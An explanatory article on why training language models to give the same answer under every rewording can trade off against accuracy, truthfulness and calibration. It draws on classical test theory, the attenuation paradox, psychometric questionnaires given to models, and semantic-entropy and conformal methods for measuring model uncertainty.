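# When training language models for answer stability trades off against truthfulness and calibration

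## Agreement, accuracy and calibration are different properties

A large language model generates an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Every word of the question feeds into its predictions, even words that don't affect the meaning, so a model will often answer the same question differently when it is reworded. Developers generally consider this a fault, and several training methods try to remove it by rewarding a model for giving the same answer under every wording. But a model can get that reward by repeating a wrong answer as well as a right one, and in either case the variation that used to indicate its uncertainty may disappear.

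A *paraphrase set* consists of several wordings of one question that all have the same correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", "Which city is Australia's capital?" and "Name the capital city of Australia." Four hypothetical models each answer five wordings of this question. The first answers Canberra every time. The second answers Sydney every time. The third answers Sydney, Melbourne, Perth, Brisbane and Adelaide in turn. The fourth assigns Canberra a 60% probability, so it answers Canberra three times and Sydney twice. Answers to which it assigns a 60% probability are correct about 60% of the time.

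| Model | Answers | Agreement | Vote share | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Canberra five times | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Same error | Sydney five times | 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Scattered errors | Five different wrong cities | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| Split | Canberra three times, Sydney twice | 0.4 | 60% | 60% |

*Agreement* is the probability that two answers to the question, drawn here from different wordings, are equivalent. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, compute it as

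P = Σ n(n − 1) / [V(V − 1)]

where V is the number of wordings, n is the number of times a particular answer appears, and the sum runs over the different answers. For the split model that gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4) = 0.4. *Vote share* is simpler: the fraction of answers that give the most common one. It ignores how the rest divide. Three Canberras and two Sydneys have the same vote share as three Canberras, a Sydney and a Perth, but agreement falls from 0.4 to 0.3.

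*Accuracy*, the fraction of answers that are correct, can vary from 0 to 100% while agreement stays at 1, as the top two rows show. Agreement can also vary from 1 to 0 while accuracy stays at zero. (Test theory, the statistics of examinations, similarly distinguishes reliability from validity.) But if a question has only one correct answer, a model that answers correctly under every wording must have an agreement of 1. This doesn't hold when a question has several good answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) points out that a model can then give different valid answers to different wordings.

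*Truthfulness* means avoiding false assertions, which a model can do by answering correctly or by saying that it does not know. A model that replied "I don't know" to all five wordings would have an agreement of 1 and an accuracy of zero, but would make no false assertions. Accuracy and truthfulness also differ widely in practice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) graded replies to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. On one subset, GPT-4.1 was right nearly twice as often as GPT-4o (39.4% against 20.9%) but also wrong nearly twice as often (50.0% against 25.5%), because GPT-4o declined to answer more of the questions. The study also had models reword each question before answering. With this step, Qwen3 8B, a small open model, went from 2.7% correct to 4.0%, which the paper counts as an improvement, but its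 wrong answers rose from 48.3% to 76.3% because it had mostly stopped declining.

### ParaRel and the measurements since

Systematic measurement of agreement across wordings starts with ParaRel, which Elazar, Kassner and colleagues introduced in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (2021). ParaRel has 328 sentence patterns for 38 kinds of fact. The model fills in the blank in a sentence such as "Homeland premiered on ___" and in a paraphrase such as "Homeland originally aired on ___". Elazar and colleagues deliberately left correctness out of their definition of consistency and measured it separately. They tested BERT and several related models of that period, and made the task easier by restricting each blank to a list of plausible candidates.

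The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both patterns in 61.1% of pairs. Its accuracy on the standard pattern was 48.1%, and the share of facts it got right under every pattern was only 29.5%. A trivial baseline, included for comparison, always named the most common answer for each kind of fact. It had 100% agreement and 23.1% accuracy.

BERT-large's answers show the behavior of three of the four imaginary models. It gave Cardiff as the capital of Wales under three different patterns. It named Microsoft as the maker of Yahoo! Messenger all three times, though the correct answer is in the product's name. For the maker of iCloud, it gave Microsoft, Google and Sony.

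Agreement did carry some information about knowledge. Accuracy and consistency were strongly correlated, at 0.67 to 0.82 depending on the model. When at least one pattern drew the right answer from BERT-large, 65.2% of pairs of patterns agreed. When no pattern did, 48.1% of pairs still gave the same wrong answer.

Newer models are still unstable, but their overall scores don't show it. GPT-4.1 scored 38.3% on SimpleQA with the original wording and 38.4% when Faghih and colleagues took its majority result across paraphrases. Yet 29.7% of the paraphrase sets contained at least two different grades. The model lost roughly as many correct answers under rewording as it gained, so its score barely changed. Qwen-3 1.7B was right on only about 1% of the questions, but 47% of its paraphrase sets contained mixed grades. Most of those sets must have mixed false answers with non-answers, a difference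 in truthfulness that accuracy doesn't measure because it counts both as not correct.

In October 2026 the same group published results for more than twenty models on six benchmarks. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the share of questions that a model gets right under some wordings and wrong under others. For the median model, this share was 55% on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 20 to 24% on mathematics and tool use. It was only 6% on SimpleQA, because most models got most of the questions wrong under every wording. Many of the models were small, and the group's earlier study found larger ones steadier, so the biggest current systems are probably steadier than these medians suggest.

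### Rewording a question and repeating it

A model can also give different answers to exactly the same question. Models usually pick each token at random in proportion to its predicted probability, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most probable token, but small differences in hardware and in the order of calculations still cause some variation.

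If the split model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40% under every wording, its answers will vary, but not because of the wording. Two samples agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 whether they come from one wording or two (a particular batch of five can come out lower, as the 0.4 in the table did). To find the effect of wording, an experimenter has to compare disagreement between wordings with disagreement between repeats of a single wording.

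Faghih and colleagues compared answers to different wordings of a question with repeated answers to the same wording. They tested four models on three benchmarks, using seven wordings per question and five samples per wording at a temperature of 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, correctness differed in 17.2% of different-wording pairs and 6.6% of same-wording pairs. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, which was right only about 1% of the time, so its answers had little room to differ in correctness. These figures track only whether answers are right or wrong, so they would miss a switch from one wrong answer to another, such as from Sydney to Perth.

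Trying five wordings once each, instead of one wording five times, also raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 percentage points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3. Testers who only repeat one wording will therefore underestimate what a model can sometimes do and overestimate how reliably it does it. *JudgeSense* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade other models' work, also controls for this by comparing how often each of 25 judges agrees with itself across rewordings and across repeats of the same wording. Rewording lowered agreement on all four of its tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes "consistency" across repeated runs from "robustness" to rewordings and other disturbances.

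Models can often change their answers when asked the same hard question repeatedly. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) wrote 500 questions from US appeals cases in which one judge had dissented, and put each to three models 20 times at temperature zero. Claude 3.5 named different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. Claude 3.5 was unstable on about a quarter as many questions as GPT-4o but was no more accurate, matching the court's decision 52.9% of the time against GPT-4o's 53.9%. High accuracy shouldn't be expected on these cases, because the judges themselves disagreed.

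### Three kinds of confidence, and how to score them

Researchers measure a model's confidence in three ways. *Token probability* is the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer as it produced them. *Vote share* is the fraction of sampled answers that match, so 14 matching answers out of 20 are treated as 70% confidence. *Stated confidence* is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses all three, taking the vote share from ten samples and the other two from a single response.

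Token probability, vote share and stated confidence need not match. Token probability depends on phrasing as well as content, since it is split between "Canberra" and "It's Canberra", and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that it need not be the probability that an answer is correct. Vote share describes how spread out a model's answers are. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme call this stability and distinguish it from confidence, which concerns a single answer. A model that always wrongly answers "Sydney" has a vote share of 100% for Sydney, yet it could write "Sydney, but I am only 10% sure" each time. Anything that makes a model's answers more uniform will raise its vote share, whether or not more of them are right.

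*Calibration* is how closely a model's confidence matches how often its answers at that confidence are correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Measuring either takes a batch of questions, because a single answer is only right or wrong. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives 90% confidence on five and gets four right, and gives 60% confidence on the other five and gets two right.

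*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (m/N) × |accuracy − confidence|

with m answers in a bin and N in all. Here it is 0.5 × |0.8 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between each confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

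Brier = (1/N) Σ (c − z)²

For the ten answers, the score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.225, where lower is better. If an answer's true chance of being correct is p, the expected score is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c equals p. A forecaster therefore does best by reporting p. A score with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

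AUROC = (pairs ranked correctly + ½ × ties) / (correct answers × wrong answers)

The ten answers make 6 × 4 = 24 such pairs, of which 12 are in the right order and 10 are ties, so AUROC is 17/24, or 0.71. Random guessing gives 0.5.

Now let the model give the same ten answers but claim 60% confidence on every one, which is exactly its overall accuracy.

| Confidence given | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
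|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60% | 60% | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.71 |
| 60% on everything | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |

Calibration error is now zero, but the confidences no longer help distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to report AUROC alongside ECE. AUROC, in turn, doesn't detect miscalibration because it depends only on ranking, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains. Adding ten points to every confidence in the top row leaves AUROC at 0.71 but raises ECE to 0.25.

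### Why people want stable answers

Some of the demand for consistent answers comes from customer service, where a company has one procedure and wants every customer to get it. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards*, by researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland, describes a bank's assistant that may give different instructions to a customer who asks "How do I close my savings account?" and one who asks how to shut it down. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan".

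In law, similar cases should have similar outcomes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare an unstable model to a Virginia judge who lost his post after settling a custody dispute by tossing a coin. Sensitivity to wording is a further problem because people with a stake in the outcome can choose the wording. *Prompting from the bench* (2025), which examines the use of models to interpret legal language, warns of "prompt shopping", in which a user varies the question until the model gives the desired reading. In its tests, adding a negation to the question shifted the rate of "covered" verdicts by 44 and 46 percentage points in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

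*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reworded questions to four systems that read pathology slides. Between 8 and 23% of the answers changed, but the study detected no change in accuracy. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues asked volunteers to act out medical scenarios with chatbots available in 2024. Two volunteers sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. The researchers expect that models will have to become more consistent before the public can rely on them for medical advice. But the advice would also have been consistent if both volunteers had been told to lie down, and a real patient who followed it might have died.

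## What test theory says about reliability and validity

Examiners have long had a similar problem. A student who sits two versions of an examination will usually get slightly different marks, and even identical marks may reflect something other than what the examination is meant to measure. Classical test theory, which goes back to work on test scores in the 1880s, is the standard mathematical account of how much of a mark is due to chance. It explains why a very unstable score can't measure anything well, and why a stable score may not either.

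### True scores and errors

The theory treats every observed score O as the sum of a true score T and a random error E:

O = T + E

A person's true score is the average they would get over a very large number of independent repeats of the test. If a student's true score is 70 marks and they get 74 today, today's error is +4.

Independent repeats aren't possible with people, who learn, get tired and remember the questions. *Functional Thought Experiments* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2002) describes how the field's main textbook, by Lord and Novick, gets around this with a story borrowed from Lazarsfeld. An interviewer asks Mr Brown whether he is in favour of the United Nations, washes his brain, and asks him again. Mr Brown is unsure, so his answers vary, and the proportion of favourable ones is his true score. A tester can run this experiment on a language model by asking the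 same question in many new conversations, since each normally starts with no trace of the last. If Canberra earns one mark and any other city earns none, the split model in the previous section, which gives Canberra a 60% probability, has a true score of 0.6.

A headache on the day of the test is a source of random error. Systematic error is the same every time. Suppose a physics test uses difficult English, which lowers the score of a student who is still learning the language by ten marks at every sitting. Averaging over repeats doesn't remove this error, so it becomes part of the "true score", which makes that name misleading. Sijtsma, Ellis and Borsboom (2024), in *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment*, stress that classical test theory doesn't assume that true scores coincide with psychological attributes, or even that testers should want to know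 them. It assumes only that errors don't correlate with true scores or with each other.

*Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(O)

Both variances are taken across people. If a class's marks have a variance of 100, of which 40 comes from differences in true scores and 60 from error, the reliability is 0.40.

Nobody can observe true scores, so testers estimate reliability from a second set of marks. They give the same test twice to estimate *test-retest* reliability, or two versions of it to estimate *parallel-forms* reliability. The two versions have different questions but the same true score for each person and the same amount of error. Their errors are unrelated, so the two sets of marks share only T. The covariance of the marks is therefore Var(T), and their correlation is Var(T)/Var(O), which is the reliability.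 In the example, marks on the two forms correlate at 0.40.

Retesting students and giving them a parallel form can produce different results. An ambiguous question may mislead the same students both times they take a test, so a retest won't reveal the problem, but a parallel form with a clearer question might.

### Why a valid test has to be reliable

*Validity* is how far scores reflect what the test is meant to measure. A common way to check it is to correlate the test scores X with some separate measure Y, such as later performance in a job. Both measures contain error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which then equals the covariance of the two true scores. But they do add to the variance of each measure, and dividing by the larger variances gives

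r(X, Y) = r(T of X, T of Y) × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

A correlation can't exceed 1, so

r(X, Y) ≤ √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

Test theorists call this weakening of correlations *attenuation*. If a test has a reliability of 0.40 and Y is perfectly reliable, the highest possible correlation between them is √0.40, or about 0.63. If Y is a supervisor's rating with a reliability of 0.80, the limit falls to √0.32, or about 0.57. The test can correlate at 0.63 with a perfectly reliable measure but only 0.40 with its own parallel form because the parallel form also contains errors.

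A test therefore has to be reliable to be valid, but a reliable test can still be invalid because the formula sets only an upper limit on validity. For example, a tape measure gives almost the same hat size every time, so hat size has a reliability close to 1. If hat size is unrelated to skill at arithmetic, the correlation between them is zero no matter how reliable the measurement is.

Whether higher reliability improves validity depends on how the tester achieves it. One way is to lengthen the test. With n parallel forms that each correlate at r, the reliability of the total is

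nr / [1 + (n − 1)r]

If five forms of a test each have a reliability of 0.40, their total has a reliability of 0.77, because the random errors partly cancel while the true scores stay the same. Suppose each form is one reading of an essay, and the true score correlates at 0.5 with the quality of the writing. One reading then correlates with quality at 0.5 × √0.40 = 0.32, and the average of five readings correlates at 0.44. A school could also raise reliability by changing what earns marks, such as by grading the essays on word count, which is perfectly reliable. If length correlates with quality at only 0.2, this change raises reliability from 0.40 to 1 but lowers validity from 0.32 to 0.20.

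This assumes that the forms are parallel. Johnson, in *Test Reliability and Correction for Attenuation*, pointed out that nonequivalent forms correlate less with each other, but that this does not tend to lower their correlations with other traits. A tester who estimates reliability from such forms will therefore underestimate the upper limit on validity.

### The attenuation paradox

In the 1940s, test theorists found that making a test more reliable could lower its validity, even if the test still measured the same ability. The formula suggests that validity should not fall under that condition.

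Gulliksen (1945), in *The Relation of Item Difficulty and Inter-Item Correlation to Test Variance*, proved that a test becomes more reliable as its items (questions) become more correlated and closer in difficulty. To maximize both reliability and the spread of scores, a tester should choose highly correlated items with difficulties as close as possible to 50%, meaning that half of the people get each one right. But the spread is greatest when half of the people score zero and half get full marks. Engelhard (1993), in *What is The Attenuation Paradox?*, quotes Gulliksen as saying that this result is undesirable "for obvious reasons", but that the test theory of the time gave no reason to reject it.

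*Maximum validity of a test with equivalent items* (Tucker, 1946) shows that making items more reliable can make a test less valid. If items of equal difficulty were perfectly reliable, they would also correlate perfectly. Each person would then pass every item or fail every item, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks. Tucker assumed that ability follows a normal distribution and calculated how well scores on a 100-item test would correlate with ability. The correlation was highest when the items correlated with each other at less than 0.3.

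Formulas from Lord (1952), in *A Theory of Test Scores*, show how the correlation rises and then falls. For 100 items of 50% difficulty that nobody can answer by guessing, they give these values:

| Correlation between items | Reliability of the test | Correlation of score with ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.59 | 0.993 | 0.93 |
| 0.80 | 0.998 | 0.87 |
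| 1 | 1 | 0.80 |

The noise in individual items is useful because it lets the total score rise gradually with ability. A slightly above-average student passes a little more than half of the items, and an excellent one passes nearly all of them. With perfectly correlated items, both students pass all 100. The Rasch Measurement Transactions note *Item Discrimination and Rasch-Andrich Thresholds Revisited* describes a test of identical items as effectively a test of one item. The bottom row is consistent with the limit in the previous section, because that limit is 1 for a perfectly reliable test and this test falls well below it.

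Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox in 1954. By the definition Engelhard quotes, a property of a test is paradoxical if validity doesn't consistently rise or consistently fall as that property increases. Loevinger concluded that "reliability is paradoxical," though she thought it reasonable to expect that the most basic concept in the field would not be.

Engelhard's follow-up, *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*, lists how other test theorists reacted. Gulliksen left the problem out of his 1950 textbook. Tucker accepted it in theory but thought it safer for items to be too reliable than not reliable enough. Davis denied that reliable items were inconsistent with efficient measurement. Humphreys stopped treating scores as points on an evenly spaced scale and used them only to rank people.

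The most detailed reply, Lord's (1954) *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argues that any discussion of the paradox needs a coefficient that allows for curves. The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line, but the relation between score and ability is S-shaped. As the items become more strongly correlated, the S gets steeper and a straight line fits it less well, even though the scores lie closer to the curve. With a coefficient that allows for curves, the paradox occurs over a smaller range but doesn't disappear. In the extreme case, where everyone scores either 0 or 100, a score shows only which half of the population someone is in, and no coefficient can recover finer differences in ability.

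Lord also thought that people greatly exaggerated how often the paradox occurs in real aptitude and achievement tests. The earlier monograph supports this by showing that scores pile up at the two ends only if each item's correlation with ability is above about 0.71. Lord noted that such high correlations are rare, which seems a good answer to Loevinger for ordinary examinations.

Lord's last point was that a single validity coefficient averages over very different people and decisions. A test should be judged by how well it separates people for a particular purpose. If the only purpose is to pass or fail students, a test on which most people score very high or very low works well, because few scores fall near the pass mark. The same test would be useless for choosing the best ten students.

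### One question in several wordings

A tester who asks a model one question in V wordings is in effect giving it V parallel forms of a one-item test.

| Test theory | Several wordings of one question |
|---|---|
| Parallel forms, or equivalent items | Wordings |
| Total score | Number of wordings that give a particular answer; as a fraction of V, the highest such total is the vote share |
| Highly correlated items | High agreement |
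| Only zero and full marks | Only unanimous results |

Tucker's extreme case fits wordings of one question better than it fits examination items. The items in an algebra test differ in content and difficulty, which keeps their correlations low, whereas wordings of one question have the same content by design. In the tests by Faghih and colleagues, Qwen-3 8B's answers to two wordings of a TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 17.2% of the time. If about half of the answers were correct, the correlation between wordings across questions was about 0.66, and it was above 0.3 at any accuracy between 15 and 85%. By Lord's formulas, a five-item test is most informative when its items correlate at about 0.6, a level he considered rare for test items. The comparison is rough, because the formulas require knowledge to be normally distributed and a model's knowledge may not be normally distributed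 across questions. But it suggests that even a small and fairly unstable model may be near the point where more agreement between wordings makes the total score less informative.

The model's case is worse than the student's in one respect, because an examiner can use the answer key to tell a zero from full marks, while the vote share is computed without a key. If a model gives the same answer every time it is asked a question, and does so for every question, its vote share is always 100%. The vote share then can't rank any correct answer above a wrong one, and its AUROC is 0.5. Whether this matters depends on the use, as Lord argued for examinations. People asking a bank's assistant how to close an account don't need a graded score, but a doctor deciding which of a model's diagnoses to check would want one.

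The comparison with examinations also depends on what the tester wants to measure. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, distinguishes research that uses a language model as a tool from research that studies the model itself. Someone who asks a model for the capital of Australia is using it as a measuring instrument to learn a fact about Australia. For this purpose, agreement across wordings corresponds to reliability, and accuracy corresponds to validity. Someone who runs a benchmark wants to know what the model can do, and so is treating it as the examinee.

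For the user, a model's false belief is like a bathroom scale that always reads five kilograms too heavy. Weighing yourself again won't reveal this systematic error, because every reading contains it, but weighing an object of known weight will. Similarly, agreement among a model's answers won't reveal that it has learned the wrong capital. The tester needs a question with a known answer or some other outside evidence. Lin's review uses a definition under which a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. A model that answers "Sydney" whatever the capital is doesn't meet this definition.

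Wording can cause either systematic or random error. If a customer always types a question the same way, the error is systematic because the phrasing pushes the answer in the same direction each time. If a tester picks wordings at random, the error is random and partly averages out. Test-retest and parallel-forms reliability differ in the same way, which is why repeating one wording makes a model look steadier than it is. Johnson's warning also applies here. If two "equivalent" wordings differ slightly in meaning, a model may be right to answer them differently, and agreement between its answers will understate its reliability.

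A more serious problem with the comparison is that reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from true differences between people, and one model answering one question provides no such differences. Var(T) is then zero, which makes reliability zero if the answers vary and undefined (0/0) if they don't. So agreement on a single question is not a reliability coefficient.

One solution is to treat questions as the test-takers. Suppose a model is asked for 100 capitals in five wordings each. It gives the right city every time for 60 countries, and for each of the other 40 it repeats one wrong city. Its scores vary between questions but not between wordings of the same question, so the reliability is 1. It would still be 1 if the model knew only ten capitals. Agreement can also be high when reliability is zero. Suppose a model has an independent 95% chance of being right under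 any wording of any question, and each question has only one possible wrong answer. Two of its answers to the same question then agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.91, but its reliability is zero because its true score is the same on every question.

Test theory also helps distinguish two ways of making a model's answers more stable. Asking a question in five wordings and taking the majority answer is similar to lengthening a test, because it reduces random error without changing the model. Agreement training changes the model, so, like a change in how a school grades its essays, it can change the true scores as well as the errors, for better or worse.

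### Psychometric tests given to language models

Another solution is to use a group of models in place of people, as researchers do when they give models questionnaires written for humans. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) review this work in *Large language model psychometrics* and see limited scientific value in only reporting a model's score on such a questionnaire. They recommend also checking the questionnaire's reliability and validity, and note that models' sensitivity to prompts and context makes it harder to assume that a respondent has stable traits.

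Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) tested both reliability and validity in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, running each five times. To measure reliability, they made three changes that shouldn't affect the answers and counted how many answers stayed the same. One change was to rephrase the items. They also had 150 Americans answer both versions, and most models were about as consistent as the people. Another change, ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon, also made little difference, and most models kept at least 75% of their answers on average.

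Reversing the order of the answer options had a much larger effect than rephrasing the items. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism scale, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% on the sexism scale. Qwen 2.5 7B had been within the human range when the items were rephrased, which suggests that it was choosing partly by position. A preference for a position is a systematic error as long as the order stays the same, so rephrasing couldn't reveal it.

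To test validity, Jung and colleagues first checked whether the questionnaires correlated with each other as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores did tend to have higher racism scores, with a correlation of 0.47, though that figure is imprecise because it comes from only 17 models. The researchers then compared the scores with what the models did in more realistic tasks, in which they wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to a new city, and advised people with moral dilemmas. The correlations were weakly positive or negative. For sexism and racism they were negative, so the models that scored as least prejudiced tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but wrote letters for women that emphasized their warmth and generosity, a stereotype that can count against female candidates.

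These results fit the rule that reliability doesn't guarantee validity, but they don't cleanly demonstrate it. The proportion of unchanged answers isn't a reliability coefficient, and a model that chose "strongly disagree" for every item would get a perfect score. Lin's review describes a related problem with coefficient alpha, a common estimate of reliability based on how strongly a test's items correlate. Training that makes models agreeable can push their answers toward socially desirable ones. This reduces the variation between items and inflates their correlations, so alpha is artificially high. Also, each task in the study by Jung and colleagues was only one of many in which prejudice might appear.

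Other studies have found different combinations of reliability and validity. Jung and colleagues report that Coda-Forno and colleagues (2023) judged an anxiety questionnaire acceptably reliable for six of 12 models. Nunes and colleagues (2024) found reasonable validity but low reliability for a morality questionnaire given to Claude 2.1 and GPT-4. Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) reported that a personality test was both reliable and valid for eight of 18 models. To get enough variation, they put descriptions of different characters in the prompts and treated each character as a person, so the result may depend on which characters they chose. Jung and colleagues left out coefficient alpha and factor analysis, a method for finding groups of items with related answers, because both need a sample of individuals and it isn't clear what that would be for language models.

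Some of the errors in this research are clearly systematic. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites models that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert". A model that tends to say yes could do so under every rewording of either statement and get a high score for agreement each time. Only comparing the answers to the two statements shows that they can't be a good measure of personality. Lin also describes work by Peereboom and colleagues (2025), in which answers to personality tests grouped mainly by whether agreeing with an item raised or lowered the score, not by trait. This is the pattern one would expect from a habit of agreeing.

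Jung and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires may fail because they ask directly about sensitive opinions. An item such as "Women are too easily offended" can trigger safeguards that a request for a reference letter does not. If that is right, training a model to answer the questionnaire more consistently would improve measured reliability but would not necessarily change the letters the model writes.

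## Disagreement as a sign of doubt, and where it fails

Some of the variation in a language model's answers is useful as a sign of doubt, although test theory treats variation in a person's answers as error that testers should reduce. If many documents in the training text give the same answer to a question, the model will usually put most of its probability on that answer and produce it almost every time. If the text contains little about the question, the probability tends to spread over several plausible answers, so the model often gives a different one when asked again.

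Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call such answers *confabulations*, meaning claims that are wrong and also arbitrary, in that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed used for sampling can change them. In one example, a model is asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Under identical instructions, it sometimes names KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D. Reading ten answers reveals that the model is unsure, which a reader would have little reason to suspect from the wrong answer alone.

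### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how widely a probability distribution is spread:

H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the probability of each possible answer and ln is the natural logarithm. H is zero if one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Computed over strings of words, entropy depends on phrasing, as token probability does: a model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" has a fairly high entropy but isn't unsure about anything that matters. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore proposed *semantic entropy*, which measures the spread over meanings instead of over strings of words. Farquhar and colleagues developed it further.

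The method begins by sampling several answers to the question. Farquhar and colleagues draw ten at a temperature of 1. They also draw one at a temperature of 0.1, which they treat as the model's best answer and check for correctness.

It then sorts the samples into clusters by meaning, putting two answers together if each entails the other. If the question is about the capital of France, "Paris" and "It's Paris" belong together, but "Paris" and "a city in France" don't, because the second doesn't entail the first. Another language model judges entailment from the answers and the question together, since "Paris" alone isn't a claim. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 answers by hand, their classifier was right about 92.7% of the time on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

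The last step adds up the probabilities within each cluster and computes the entropy of the totals. Kuhn and colleagues give this example:

| Answers and their probabilities | Ordinary entropy | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

In the bottom row, the two Paris answers form one cluster with probability 0.9, so the entropy is −0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33. If a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, a tester can use the fraction of samples in each cluster instead. Farquhar and colleagues found that this works about as well.

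They tested the method on six models and five sets of questions, without giving the models any source passages. Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790 for telling right answers from wrong ones, against 0.691 for ordinary entropy. *P(True)*, which measures confidence as the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether its answer is true, reached 0.698. A classifier trained on labelled examples, which semantic entropy doesn't need, reached 0.687.

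Clustering answers by meaning can wrongly separate answers that agree. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 70B answered "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

### Vote share and prediction sets across wordings

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy by asking each question repeatedly in the same wording. Rewording a question usually changes a model's answers more than repeating it does, so using several wordings might reveal doubt that repetition misses. The simplest method is to treat the share of wordings that produce an answer as the confidence in that answer.

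Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tried this with 7,731 facts, each written in five sentence templates. Models of up to 12 billion parameters chose from a list of candidate answers. The researchers compared the vote share with an averaged probability, which is the sum of the model's probabilities for the answer in the templates that produced it, divided by five. If three templates produce Canberra, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the vote share is 0.6 and the averaged probability is 2.1/5 = 0.42.

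The plain vote share did much worse. For Llama 3.1 8B, its Brier score was 0.110, against 0.076 for the averaged probability. For OPT-125M, a very small model, it was 0.273 against 0.130, and claiming 50% confidence in every answer would have scored 0.25. This is probably because a model can choose the same answer under every template without giving it much probability. If five templates all produce Sydney with probability 0.3, the vote share is 100% but the averaged probability is still 0.3. The comparison with ordinary voting is limited because, when the templates disagreed, Kissling and colleagues scored the answer with the lowest probability, not the most common one.

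*Conformal prediction* expresses a model's doubt as a list of answers instead of a number. The list is meant to contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. To set the threshold for inclusion, the tester takes questions with known answers and gives each correct answer a score of 1 minus its predicted probability. If 90% of those scores are at or below 0.85, the list for a new question includes every answer with a probability of at least 0.15. The list has one answer when the model gives that answer nearly all the probability, and several when the probability is split among a few. The 90% rate is an average over questions, and it holds only if the new questions are statistically like the ones used to set the threshold.

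Rewording can break that condition. In *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026) average each answer's score over up to six paraphrases before applying the threshold, so that the list doesn't depend on a single wording. They also replace the model's own probabilities with those of a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations and the correct answers.

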